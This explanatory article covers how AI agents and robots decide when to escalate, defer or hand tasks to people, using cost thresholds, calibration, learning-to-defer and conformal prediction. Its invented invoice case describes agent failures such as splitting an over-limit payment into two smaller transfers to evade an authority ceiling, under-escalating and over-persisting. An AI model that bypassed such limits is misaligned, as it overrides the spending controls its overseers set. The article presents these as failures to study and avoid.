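# How AI agents escalate, defer and hand tasks back to people

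## What does it mean for an agent to hand a task back?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools or acting in the world. An agent asked to file a week of travel receipts will read each photograph, fill in the company's expense form, submit it and check the response before continuing, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Most office agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to read and write language. Warehouse robots and driverless taxis are agents too.

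When an agent cannot do a task or lacks permission to finish it, it should stop and pass the work to a person in a way that lets them carry on. Developers call this escalating, deferring, abstaining or handing off, but they use these terms loosely, sometimes for different acts.

### The loop

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI stresses that the system gets tasks done independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The programmer Simon Willison crowdsourced 211 definitions on Twitter and later settled on a short one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any function the agent can call, such as a database search or a command to send an email.

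Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and corrects the plan, repeating until it finishes or has to consult a person. For example, if the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap that the agent hasn't been given, the agent might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Developers also set conditions that end the loop from outside. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes errors and a maximum number of turns among these conditions, and describes an agent that can halt on failure and transfer control back to the user.

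Within those bounds, nothing in the loop requires the agent to ask a question. At each turn it can call a tool or consult someone, so calling a tool is also a decision not to consult. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) make this point in *Act or Escalate?* about every tool call, response and committed change. An agent that finishes a job in forty steps without asking anyone has decided forty times not to ask, and whoever assigned the job usually sees none of those decisions.

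### An invoice with two problems

In an invented case, a furniture maker runs an accounts agent that can read the company's email and supplier records, and prepare and send bank transfers. It may send up to £10,000 per invoice without approval. On Tuesday, a clerk tells it to pay the latest invoice from Harlow Timber, a long-standing supplier, by Friday. The agent finds the invoice in the inbox, and it matches the order and the delivery note, so the company clearly owes the money. But the total is £18,400, and the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in Harlow's record. According to a note at the bottom of the invoice, Harlow has changed banks.

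Suppliers sometimes change banks, but fraudsters also send invoices that look exactly like a supplier's, with their own account number. The agent can't tell which has happened from its email or records. Calling the phone number the company already has for Harlow would settle it, but the agent has no phone.

The doubtful account is a competence limit, a point past which the agent is unlikely to do the task correctly. The sum is an authority limit, a point past which the agent has no permission to act, however able it is. If the agent had a phone, it could check the account, but it still could not make the payment, because £18,400 is above its £10,000 ceiling. If the ceiling were raised to £50,000 instead, the agent would be allowed to pay but still would not know whose account it was paying into. As things stand, the task is infeasible, meaning that the agent cannot complete it with the tools,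 information and permissions available.

People set an agent's authority limits and can put them wherever they like. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. Authority limits can be exact. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires. Competence limits are rarely given as a number, so the agent has to infer them from its situation, and it can infer wrongly.

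The two kinds can overlap. OpenAI recommends human intervention after repeated failures, which is a matter of competence, and before high-risk actions such as making payments, which looks like a matter of authority. But it recommends the second only until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. Some authority limits, then, are guesses about competence written down as rules, and the furniture maker's £10,000 limit may well be one. An agent that exceeds the limit because it is confident in the payment still breaks the rule, which was written for just that situation.

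An agent can also lack information that skill cannot supply. If Harlow had two unpaid invoices and the clerk had said only "pay Harlow", the agent could not learn which one the clerk meant by studying the invoices. Anthropic separates gaps that an agent can fill by its own research from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. These questions count as a competence limit too, though one short answer from the user is usually enough to resolve them.

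### How sure is sure enough

An agent can check its authority limit by comparing two numbers, but to check its competence limit it has to estimate how likely it is to be right, and a bad estimate is worse than none. The estimates need to be calibrated, which means that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a calibrated agent gives answers with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent of them are right.

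Suppose that over a year the accounts agent assigns 80 percent confidence to each of its readings of 200 invoices. If 160 of those readings are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 120 are right, it is overconfident, and the company has 80 mistakes where it expected 40. An escalation threshold is the confidence below which an agent passes the decision to a person, and where to set it depends on what a mistake costs compared with a person's time. With a threshold of 75 percent, the overconfident agent would process all 200 invoices without asking anyone, although it is right on only 60 percent of them. An underconfident agent has the opposite problem and sends people cases it would have got right.

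Calibration is not sufficient either. An agent that gets four invoices in five right and reports 80 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the invoices it got wrong.

### Five things an agent can do when it stops

"Ask a human" can refer to at least five different actions. Most of them differ in who makes the next decision or who has the task afterwards.

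| Act | In the invoice case | Who decides next | Who holds the task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The agent asks which of two Harlow invoices the clerk means | The agent, once it has the answer | The agent |
| Deferral | The agent asks the clerk to choose between the old account and the new one | The person, in the agent's place | The agent |
| Approval request | The agent prepares a transfer of £18,400 and asks permission to send it | The person, who accepts or refuses | The agent |
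| Abstention | The agent declines to pay | Nobody, until someone picks it up | Possibly nobody |
| Handoff | The agent gives the whole invoice to the finance manager, with what it has found | The recipient | The recipient |

Escalation is the broader term for an agent passing a decision or a task to a person because the agent should not settle it alone. Deferrals and approval requests each escalate a single decision, while a full handoff escalates the task. A clarifying question is not an escalation, because the agent asks only for missing information, then keeps the task and makes the decision itself.

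*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording the shared work of people and agents, gives clarifying questions and handoffs separate entries in the log. Its version of the clarifying question, called a whisper, has fixed options, a deadline and a default in case nobody answers, and the agent then finishes the job. In its example of a handoff, the recipient has to accept before the system reassigns the tasks.

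Deferral and approval give the same result on both tests, and software can treat them alike. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines "escalate" as routing a decision to a higher authority while the agent is suspended, waiting for the response. Deferral and approval differ in how much the agent has already decided. An agent that requests approval has made a choice, which the person can veto, while an agent that defers leaves the choice open. This difference can blur under CHAP, where a person may edit the agent's draft and approve the edited version, and so make the choice themselves.

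Abstention means declining to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes over. Usage varies more for this term than for the others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, count a request for clarification as abstention, but not a silent halt partway through a task. It seems better to separate questions from refusals, because an agent that asks a question still has the task, while after a bare refusal perhaps no one does. Google Cloud's developer documentation makes the same distinction, in that a task in the state "input required" is only interrupted, while "rejected" is final. Shahid and colleagues add that an abstention must look different from silence, a timeout or a failure. For example, a clerk who has heard nothing by Friday cannot tell whether the agent refused to pay Harlow, crashed, or paid.

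A handoff transfers a task to a person, along with responsibility for it and the information the person needs to continue. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that delegation assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, and that an AI system can delegate to a human, just as a human can delegate to an AI system. Developers also use "handoff" for one agent passing work to another. This is easier than handing work to a person, who may be unavailable and will not want to read the whole conversation. In OpenAI's toolkit, the second agent receives the conversation so far and starts immediately.

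### The five stages of a handoff

An agent hands a task to a person in five stages. It detects that it has reached a limit, stops safely, gathers the information the person needs, reaches that person, and then resumes or closes the task.

Problems are harder to notice when they appear midway through a task. Liu and colleagues distinguish triggers that are visible at the start, in the instruction or the list of tools, from those that emerge only as the agent works. Both of Harlow's problems are of the second kind, since the clerk's message mentioned neither the sum nor the account. The agent fails at this stage if it reads "we have changed banks" as routine news, copies the new number into the transfer and moves on.

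Stopping safely means leaving nothing half done that a person cannot undo. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. It cancels first, finds no suitable seat, and reports the problem to a traveller who now has no flight. If it had checked for the seat before cancelling, the traveller would still have had the original flight. Tomašev and colleagues include reversibility among the features that should govern how people delegate. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it or deleting a database is not. The accounts agent can safely stop after preparing a transfer but before sending it. Stopping just after it has overwritten Harlow's bank details in the supplier record would be unsafe, because the next person to compare the invoice with the record will find that they agree.

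The agent then packages the task for the person taking it over. The invoice example shows how leaving something out can cause harm. Suppose the agent writes only that the payment exceeds its £10,000 ceiling. The finance manager sees a familiar supplier and a genuine order, and approves the payment. That settles the authority limit, but nobody has looked at the competence limit, and the money now goes to the doubtful account with a manager's approval.

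The note also has to reach someone who is available and can settle the matter. If it goes to the clerk who gave the instruction, and the clerk is on leave until Monday, this stage has failed, however good the note is. People also have limits on their authority. Shahid and colleagues describe a goodwill credit that is too large for one reviewer to approve, so it goes to a vote among several. Harlow's invoice may need to go to two people, one to phone the supplier and one with the authority to approve £18,400.

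The last stage is easy to forget because by then the problem seems over. The manager rings Harlow, hears that the new account is genuine, and pays through the bank's website. No one tells the agent, so its task stays open, waiting for approval. On Friday somebody approves everything in the queue, and the agent pays Harlow again.

### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent is not at fault merely for reaching a limit. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) focus on the agent's conduct and leave plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, out of their list of delegation failures. On that view, an agent that cannot verify a bank account and says so has behaved well. The two opposite errors they name are under-escalation, which is taking consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking, and over-escalation, which is seeking permission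 or input when the agent should have proceeded without it.

An agent can also give up too late or too early. Over-persistence means carrying on after the agent's own observations show that it can't make progress without outside help. An example is resubmitting an £18,400 payment all afternoon after the payment system has refused it for being over the ceiling. Splitting the sum into two payments of £9,200 would also be over-persistence, and it would breach the agent's authority. A premature handoff means giving a task back before trying reasonable steps that would have solved it, such as returning the invoice because the file failed to open the first time.

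When an agent asks too little, the loss is whatever its mistake costs, which in Harlow's case could be the full £18,400. That loss can be repeated many times, since an agent that accepts one false account number will probably accept the next, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju warn of errors spreading at scale. Some performance measures hide these losses. Customer-service departments, for example, track a containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human worker. A customer who gives up in disgust raises that rate as much as one who gets an answer.

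An agent that escalates everything saves nobody any work. It can also make the people answering less careful. Anthropic notes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. A clerk who has clicked "approve" on sixty ordinary invoices that morning is quite likely to approve the Harlow invoice too, even though its bank details have changed.

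## When is asking a person cheaper than carrying on?

If a company can measure the cost of a mistake and of a person's time in the same unit, it can work out how sure an agent should be before acting alone.

### The cost rule

Call the cost of a wrong action c_w and the cost of a person's time for one question c_l. Assume for now that a correct action costs nothing and that the person always gives the right answer. Let p be the agent's chance of being right. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Asking costs c_l every time. Acting is cheaper when

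(1 − p) × c_w < c_l

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives

p > 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 75 percent if a mistake costs four times as much as a question, and 98 percent if it costs fifty times as much.

The threshold should therefore rise with the stakes of each task. Suppose ten minutes of the finance manager's time costs the furniture maker £5. If the bank couldn't recover £18,400 paid into a fraudster's account, the agent would need to be 99.97 percent sure of the account before paying. For a £40 sandpaper invoice, it would need to be only 87.5 percent sure.

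Sometimes asking a person costs too much to be worthwhile at all. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note that declining to answer has to cost less than guessing does on average. A coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so if asking a person costs more than half as much as a mistake, tossing a coin costs less on average.

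The idea dates back to Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which treated the automatic reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer puts a cost on each outcome and minimises the expected total, and the machine can reject a character, such as a smudged one, instead of naming it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form, known as Chow's rule: if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine rejects a case when the most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − c. With c equal to c_l/c_w, this is the rule above. Chow's rejection is an abstention, though, since the rule holds whether or not anyone takes over the rejected case.

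An agent can follow the rule without knowing p exactly, because a wrong estimate does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2. The agent should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.8.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of value by asking a question and 4 by making a mistake, so it does better to ask when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. The agent receives 100 tasks of three kinds.

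| Number of tasks | Chance of success | Average cost of acting, per task | Cost of asking, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1 |

If the agent always acts, it makes 21 mistakes on average, which cost 84. If it always asks, the questions cost 100. Under the rule, it acts on the 60 easy tasks, where it makes six mistakes costing 24, and asks about the other 40, for a total cost of 64.

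DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that for a perfectly calibrated agent, 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. With a lower threshold, the agent acts on some tasks where asking would have a lower expected cost, and with a higher one, it asks about some tasks it should do itself. Strictly, the threshold is unique only if tasks occur at every level of confidence. In the example, any threshold above 70 percent and up to 90 percent gives the same cost of 64.

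The second theorem is that if an agent's estimates are all off by the same amount, μ, its expected cost rises with the size of that bias, in either direction. Such an agent escalates when p + μ is below the threshold, or equivalently when p is below the threshold minus μ. With a threshold of 75 percent, an agent that overstates its confidence by ten points therefore behaves like a calibrated agent with a threshold of 65 percent. Raising a threshold slightly from τ switches the tasks at τ from acting, which costs (1 − τ) × c_w, to asking, which costs c_l. This lowers expected cost when τ is below the best threshold and raises it when τ is above, so expected cost increases as the threshold moves away from the best one in either direction.

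If the agent in the example overstates its confidence by 0.1, it rates the 0.7 tasks at 0.8 and acts on them. Those tasks then cost 36 units instead of 30, and the total rises from 64 to 70. Understating confidence by 0.1 doesn't change the total here, because the 0.9 tasks still clear the threshold at 0.8. Understating it by 0.2 sends all 100 tasks to a person and costs 100, more than the 84 it would cost to act on every task. If mistakes cost 10 units each, always acting would be worse than always asking, because it would cost 210.

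A company can measure a constant bias in probability estimates and subtract it, but real estimates are too high on some kinds of task and too low on others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. Hendrickx and colleagues similarly note that a single threshold assumes equally good calibration everywhere.

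They also distinguish two reasons for doubt. A case is ambiguous if the available information fits more than one answer. Harlow's invoice is ambiguous, so training the agent on more invoices would not help. A case is novel if it is unlike anything the agent has seen, as the company's first invoice in Turkish would be. Novelty is probably the worse problem for the cost rule, because the confidence figure is least reliable in novel cases. Roboticists often use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from a sample of past errors instead of assuming the stated confidence is accurate.

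### When the person can be wrong too

People make mistakes as well. If the person errs with probability q, asking costs c_l + q × c_w, and the comparison becomes

(1 − p) × c_w < c_l + q × c_w

so the agent should act when p > 1 − c_l/c_w − q. A person who is wrong one time in ten lowers the threshold in the example from 75 to 65 percent. This changes the decision for the 0.7 tasks. Asking about one of them now costs 1.4 on average and acting still costs 1.2, so the agent should keep them.

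| Policy | Total cost if the person is always right | Total cost if the person errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 84 | 84 |
| Always ask | 100 | 140 |
| Act above 75 percent | 64 | 80 |
| Act above 65 percent | 70 | 74 |

The overconfident agent described earlier in effect acts whenever it is more than 65 percent likely to be right. When the person it would otherwise ask can make mistakes, it costs the company less than a calibrated agent that still uses the 75 percent threshold, because its overconfidence happens to offset the company's overestimate of its staff. A company looking only at the total bill could easily conclude that the agent is well calibrated.

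The value of q also depends on what the person does with the question. A finance manager who phones Harlow will almost never be wrong about the bank account, but one who approves the payment from an incomplete note may well be. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the general condition that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the consultation fee.

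### Learning when the person is better

Using a single q for every task is still too crude, because people are good at some cases and bad at others. Suppose the person in the example never errs on the 0.7 tasks but gets half of the 0.4 tasks wrong. Asking about a 0.4 task then costs 3, while acting costs 2.4. The agent should therefore hand over the 0.7 tasks, even though it is fairly sure about them, and keep the 0.4 tasks, even though it will probably get them wrong.

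Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called training such systems "learning to defer". Their example is a program that screens for melanoma and is poor at spotting the unpigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, it passes cases to a doctor when its confidence is low. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the program should answer despite its low confidence.

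Training penalizes systems built on Chow's idea by a fixed amount each time they decline to decide a case. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the loss from the person's decision on the case, so their method requires a record of the person's decisions. They prove that the two methods are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every case.

They tested the method on data about defendants who might reoffend and patients who might have other serious illnesses. Because records of real decisions were hard to get, a second program with extra information simulated the person. In one experiment, they made this simulated person unreliable on younger defendants or on male patients by flipping each decision about them with a probability of 30 percent. The simulated person was then less accurate overall than the first program, but the best combinations of the two still performed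 better than either one alone. The program that had learned to defer passed on more cases from the group where the simulated person was reliable and fewer from the other group.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, ignoring the cost of the person's time, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the system to be right on that case. This is the earlier formula with c_l set to zero and a separate q for each case.

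One way to decide when to defer is to train the system on its own, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this can waste the system's capacity. They describe data with two groups of cases, a majority that the expert handles perfectly and a minority that a simple program could learn. Trained alone, the program has to fit both groups and does badly on both. Trained together with the rule for deferring, it can leave the majority to the expert and specialise in the rest. In 200 similar simulated trials, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

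The gain was smaller with labels from real people. On a set of small photographs, which an average human labeller got right 95.2 percent of the time, the system and labeller together reached 96.3 percent accuracy with joint training and 95.1 percent with separate training. The jointly trained system also sent 48 percent of the images to the labeller, compared with 21 percent for the separately trained one. That is about 23 extra questions for each error avoided, so the improvement is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than about 23 times as bad as a question. The training included no penalty for using the labeller's time, although Mozannar and Sontag note that one is easy to add.

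### Stopping partway through a long task

An agent on a long task can hand over at any step, and it can better judge its chances of success as it works. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) describes a method that checks at each step whether deferring now would give a better outcome than deferring one step later. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out a similar comparison for language models, but the agent hands over to a stronger model, not to a person. The algebra is the same for a person, but the costs would be very different.

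The agent starts with an estimate of its chance of success, based on past tasks, and updates it after every step. Suppose it succeeds on 60 percent of such tasks, or odds of 3 to 2. It then sees a signal that is twice as common in runs that fail as in runs that succeed, such as unusual uncertainty about the next word. The odds halve to 3 to 4, and the estimate falls to 43 percent. A second such signal lowers it to 27 percent. Shaikh stresses that developers have to learn what each signal means from past runs with known results, because a model can be confident and wrong.

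At each step the agent compares two costs. Going on costs the remaining steps plus the chance of failure times c_w. Handing over costs c_l + q × c_w, as before. The steps already taken appear on neither side, so an agent that has spent forty steps on a task has no more reason to continue than one that has spent four. The threshold becomes

1 − c_l/c_w − q + (cost of the remaining steps)/c_w

If the remaining work costs 0.4 units, the threshold in the example rises from 65 to 75 percent. An agent with a 70 percent chance of success should therefore hand the task over if that much work remains, but finish it if almost none does.

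This comparison assumes the agent must hand over now or not at all. If the agent can wait, the next step may show whether it will succeed, and that information has some value. Shaikh calculates this value by working backwards from the last step, where there is nothing more to learn. In a simulation with 40 steps per task, the now-or-never rule set a first threshold of 83 percent. It handed over 62 percent of tasks after one step and 68 percent in total, with an accuracy of 93.4 percent. The backward calculation kept the threshold between 2 and 8 percent for almost the whole run and raised it to 75 percent at the end. It handed over 40 percent of tasks, with an accuracy of 96.0 percent.

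Waiting so long before handing over made sense only because each step cost little. When Shaikh made the cost of each step ten times as high, the threshold for the first half of the run rose to about 100 percent, meaning that the agent should hand over at once. The extra steps also have to be harmless, so an agent should not cancel a traveller's flight just to gather more information.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62 percent of them and the larger one 81 percent. With the option of handing tasks to the larger model partway through, the pair solved about 75 percent and generated 30 percent less text than when the small model finished every attempt before the decision. But early in a run the estimate of success was hardly better than chance, so an agent that stops early is acting on weak evidence.

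The larger model failed on 19 percent of all tasks, but on 44 percent (43 of 97) of those the small model had failed. Many human experts probably also make more errors on the cases an agent fails, since those cases are often hard for everyone. If so, a company that estimates q from its staff's average error rate will overestimate how much escalation helps.

### What the formulas leave out

The cost rule works on averages, so it suits mistakes that a company can absorb and correct much better than it suits irreversible harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up costs. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe at every step has a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand steps without a catastrophe.

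Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can learn only by asking a mentor either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one every time. They also give a method that does better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. With this method, the agent asks less often over time and its extra risk, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reaches a similar result with an agent that asks when it meets an unfamiliar situation. In both papers, an answer also helps with later cases, a benefit that the cost rule does not include.

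Companies also rarely know c_w, the cost of a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption that costs are known and fixed among the limitations of their work. A rough estimate may be good enough. In the 100-task example with a reliable person, the agent makes the same decisions whether a mistake costs 3.5 or 9.5 times as much as a question. A company that can't estimate the cost even roughly can decide how many cases its staff will review and have the agent send them the ones it is least sure of. Chow had already considered this approach, minimising errors for a given rejection rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) develops it with separate limits on rejections.

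c_l covers the minutes a person spends answering, but not the hours a question may wait for an answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of deferring depend on how busy the experts are. A deadline can also change the decision, even when experts are free. Suppose the furniture maker will owe a £50 late fee if its agent stops to ask. Asking then costs £55 instead of £5. For Harlow's invoice, the threshold falls only from 99.97 to 99.7 percent, and the agent should still ask. For the £40 sandpaper invoice, asking costs more than the worst possible mistake, so the agent should pay without asking.

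## How do robots decide when to ask for help?

The cost rule needs an estimate of the agent's chance of success, but some early robots didn't need one because their designers already knew what the robots couldn't do. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Wheeled wonder*, robots called CoBots began guiding people and carrying objects around two of the university's buildings in 2011. CoBots can navigate corridors but have no arms to press a lift button, so they need a person's help every time they change floors.

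The person a robot needs to ask for help may not be there. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people whom a CoBot should ask for help with the lift. Most thought it should first try at the lift itself, where anyone waiting would be pressing the button anyway. Under the method they built on these answers, the robot waits at the lift for a limited time and then drives to an office. It chooses the office by weighing the distance, how likely the occupant is to be in and free, and how recently and how often it has asked them before.

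*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-week trial in which a CoBot completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent about a quarter of that time waiting for people, including 62 minutes for help with the lift and 78 minutes for whoever had requested the task. If nobody helped within five minutes, it emailed the research group. The robot used markers outside the lifts to identify each floor, so if someone told it to get out on the wrong one, it could detect the mistake and ask for help getting back in.

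A person who is willing to help a robot still has to understand its request. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, by Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, describes robots that assemble an IKEA table. The robots compare each part's position with the plan, and when something has gone wrong, they work out what a person could do to fix it. A program then searches for the sentence that a listener is most likely to interpret as a request for that action. If several white table legs are in view, "Give me the white leg" could mean any of them, so the program chooses "Give me the white leg that is on the black table."

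In an online test, people read a request and chose the matching action from five videos. They chose correctly 21 percent of the time after "Help me", which is hardly better than guessing, 64 percent after requests written by the program, and 94 percent after requests the researchers wrote by hand. Sixteen people then helped the real robots, and the share of error-free help rose from 57 percent with "Please help me" to 78 percent with the specific requests. The experimenters still had to step in 19 times to protect the hardware, each time without a request from the robots.

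### How KnowNo turns probabilities into a question

The limits of a robot that plans with a language model are harder to see, because the model can assign high confidence to a wrong action. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask for help. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

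The language model first writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The program then prompts the model to choose the correct letter and reads the probability of each letter. Using letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo sets its cut-off by conformal prediction, using a calibration set of cases with known answers. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. A score of 0.05 means the model gave that option a 95 percent chance, and a score of 0.9 means it gave only 10 percent.

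The user chooses a permitted error rate, ε. With N calibration cases, the program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

(N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

This score is the quantile, q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the permitted error is 10 percent. Then 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. This is a deferral, because the person picks the action. When the model gives them 0.80 and 0.10, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and puts it in the microwave without asking.

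Conformal prediction guarantees that the surviving options include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its correct option's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The robot discards the correct option only if that score ranks 19th or 20th, which happens at most 10 percent of the time.

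The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model is often confident and wrong, the calibration scores are high, so q rises, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. A bad model therefore takes up more of the user's time.

Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee from options to tasks by assuming that the person always answers correctly. If only the correct option remains, the robot takes it, and if others remain too, the person chooses the correct one. In tasks with several steps, the risk of an error builds up from step to step, so Ren and colleagues score whole tasks. A task's score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave the correct option at any step. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.6. The robot applies the resulting cut-off at every step, and the guarantee then covers the whole task.

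### KnowNo on a table and in a kitchen

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation, with a robot arm that moved blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the place ("next to the green bowl"). The researchers set a target of 85 percent success and ran 200 trials of each method on each kind of instruction. The closest competing method, Simple Set, used the same probabilities but treated them as accurate, adding options from the most likely down until their total passed the target. Other methods asked the model whether it was certain, which gave the user no way to choose a success rate. KnowNo came closest to 85 percent overall. With the vaguest instructions, it needed up to 24 percent less help than Simple Set for the same success rate.

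Two more experiments used real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model could see. In the other, a wheeled robot put objects away or threw them out in an office kitchen. Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning accuracy, so the two differed mainly in how much help they needed.

| Experiment | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a question |
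|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

These rates of asking are high partly because the researchers made so many of the instructions ambiguous. In the kitchen, asking 67 questions per hundred tasks led to 25 more completed tasks, or about 2.7 questions for each extra one. By the cost rule, KnowNo was better than never asking only if a failure was worse than having to answer about 2.7 questions. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave is easily that bad, but putting an apple in the wrong bin might not be. KnowNo asks as often as it must to achieve an error rate the user picks, without comparing the harm of a failure with the burden of a question. When Ren and colleagues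 switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the planner still chose correctly 87 percent of the time, but it asked for help in 86 percent of trials.

### Robots that ask each other first

A team of 15 robots that can each take 28 actions has about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions to choose from. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose in turn instead, each with its own short list and a record of what the others have chosen. They tested the method on 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. With a target of 90 percent, 94.6 percent of the plans were correct, and the robots needed help with 4.4 percent of decisions. In a separate test with two robots and a smaller language model, the help rate was 8 percent, compared with 30 percent for a planner that chose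 for both robots at once.

A robot with more than one option left can ask its teammates for help before it asks a person. It proposes a new order in which the robots choose, and the whole team chooses again. In one mission, the first robot was undecided between going to a water bottle and to the closed fridge that contained it. When a different robot chose first, only the fridge was left as an option. Wang and colleagues tried one reordering in each of five uncertain cases, and it resolved the uncertainty in two of them.

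It is doubtful that reordering the robots counts as help, because it gives them no new information about the world. Retrying until only one option remains also favours orders in which the model happens to be confident, whether or not it is right. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration cases can include different orders. But a team that keeps reordering until the model is no longer uncertain is not using a random order. The researchers' main success tests don't settle whether the guarantee holds, because every uncertain decision in them went straight to a person.

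### What the guarantee leaves out

A 90 percent guarantee is an average over situations. A robot that succeeds at 80 easy tasks and at half of 20 hard ones meets it exactly. The same robot would fail about half the time for a user who mostly requests hard tasks, even though the guarantee still holds.

The basic guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so the cut-off from a small set can miss the promised rate by chance. With 19 cases and a permitted error of 10 percent, about one set in twelve produces a cut-off that keeps the correct option less than 80 percent of the time. To fix this, Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and made the cut-off stricter, so that the promised rate holds for at least 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling 400 cases took only about an hour and a half for tasks with one step and four hours for longer ones.

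More calibration data from one setting won't help if the robot is then used in a different one. The counting argument works only if the new situation could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues made sure of this by drawing both from the same set of scenarios, but it may not hold when a robot moves to another household. Conformal prediction can therefore correct a model's overconfidence on familiar tasks, but it offers no guarantee on novel ones, where confidence figures are least reliable, as described in the last section.

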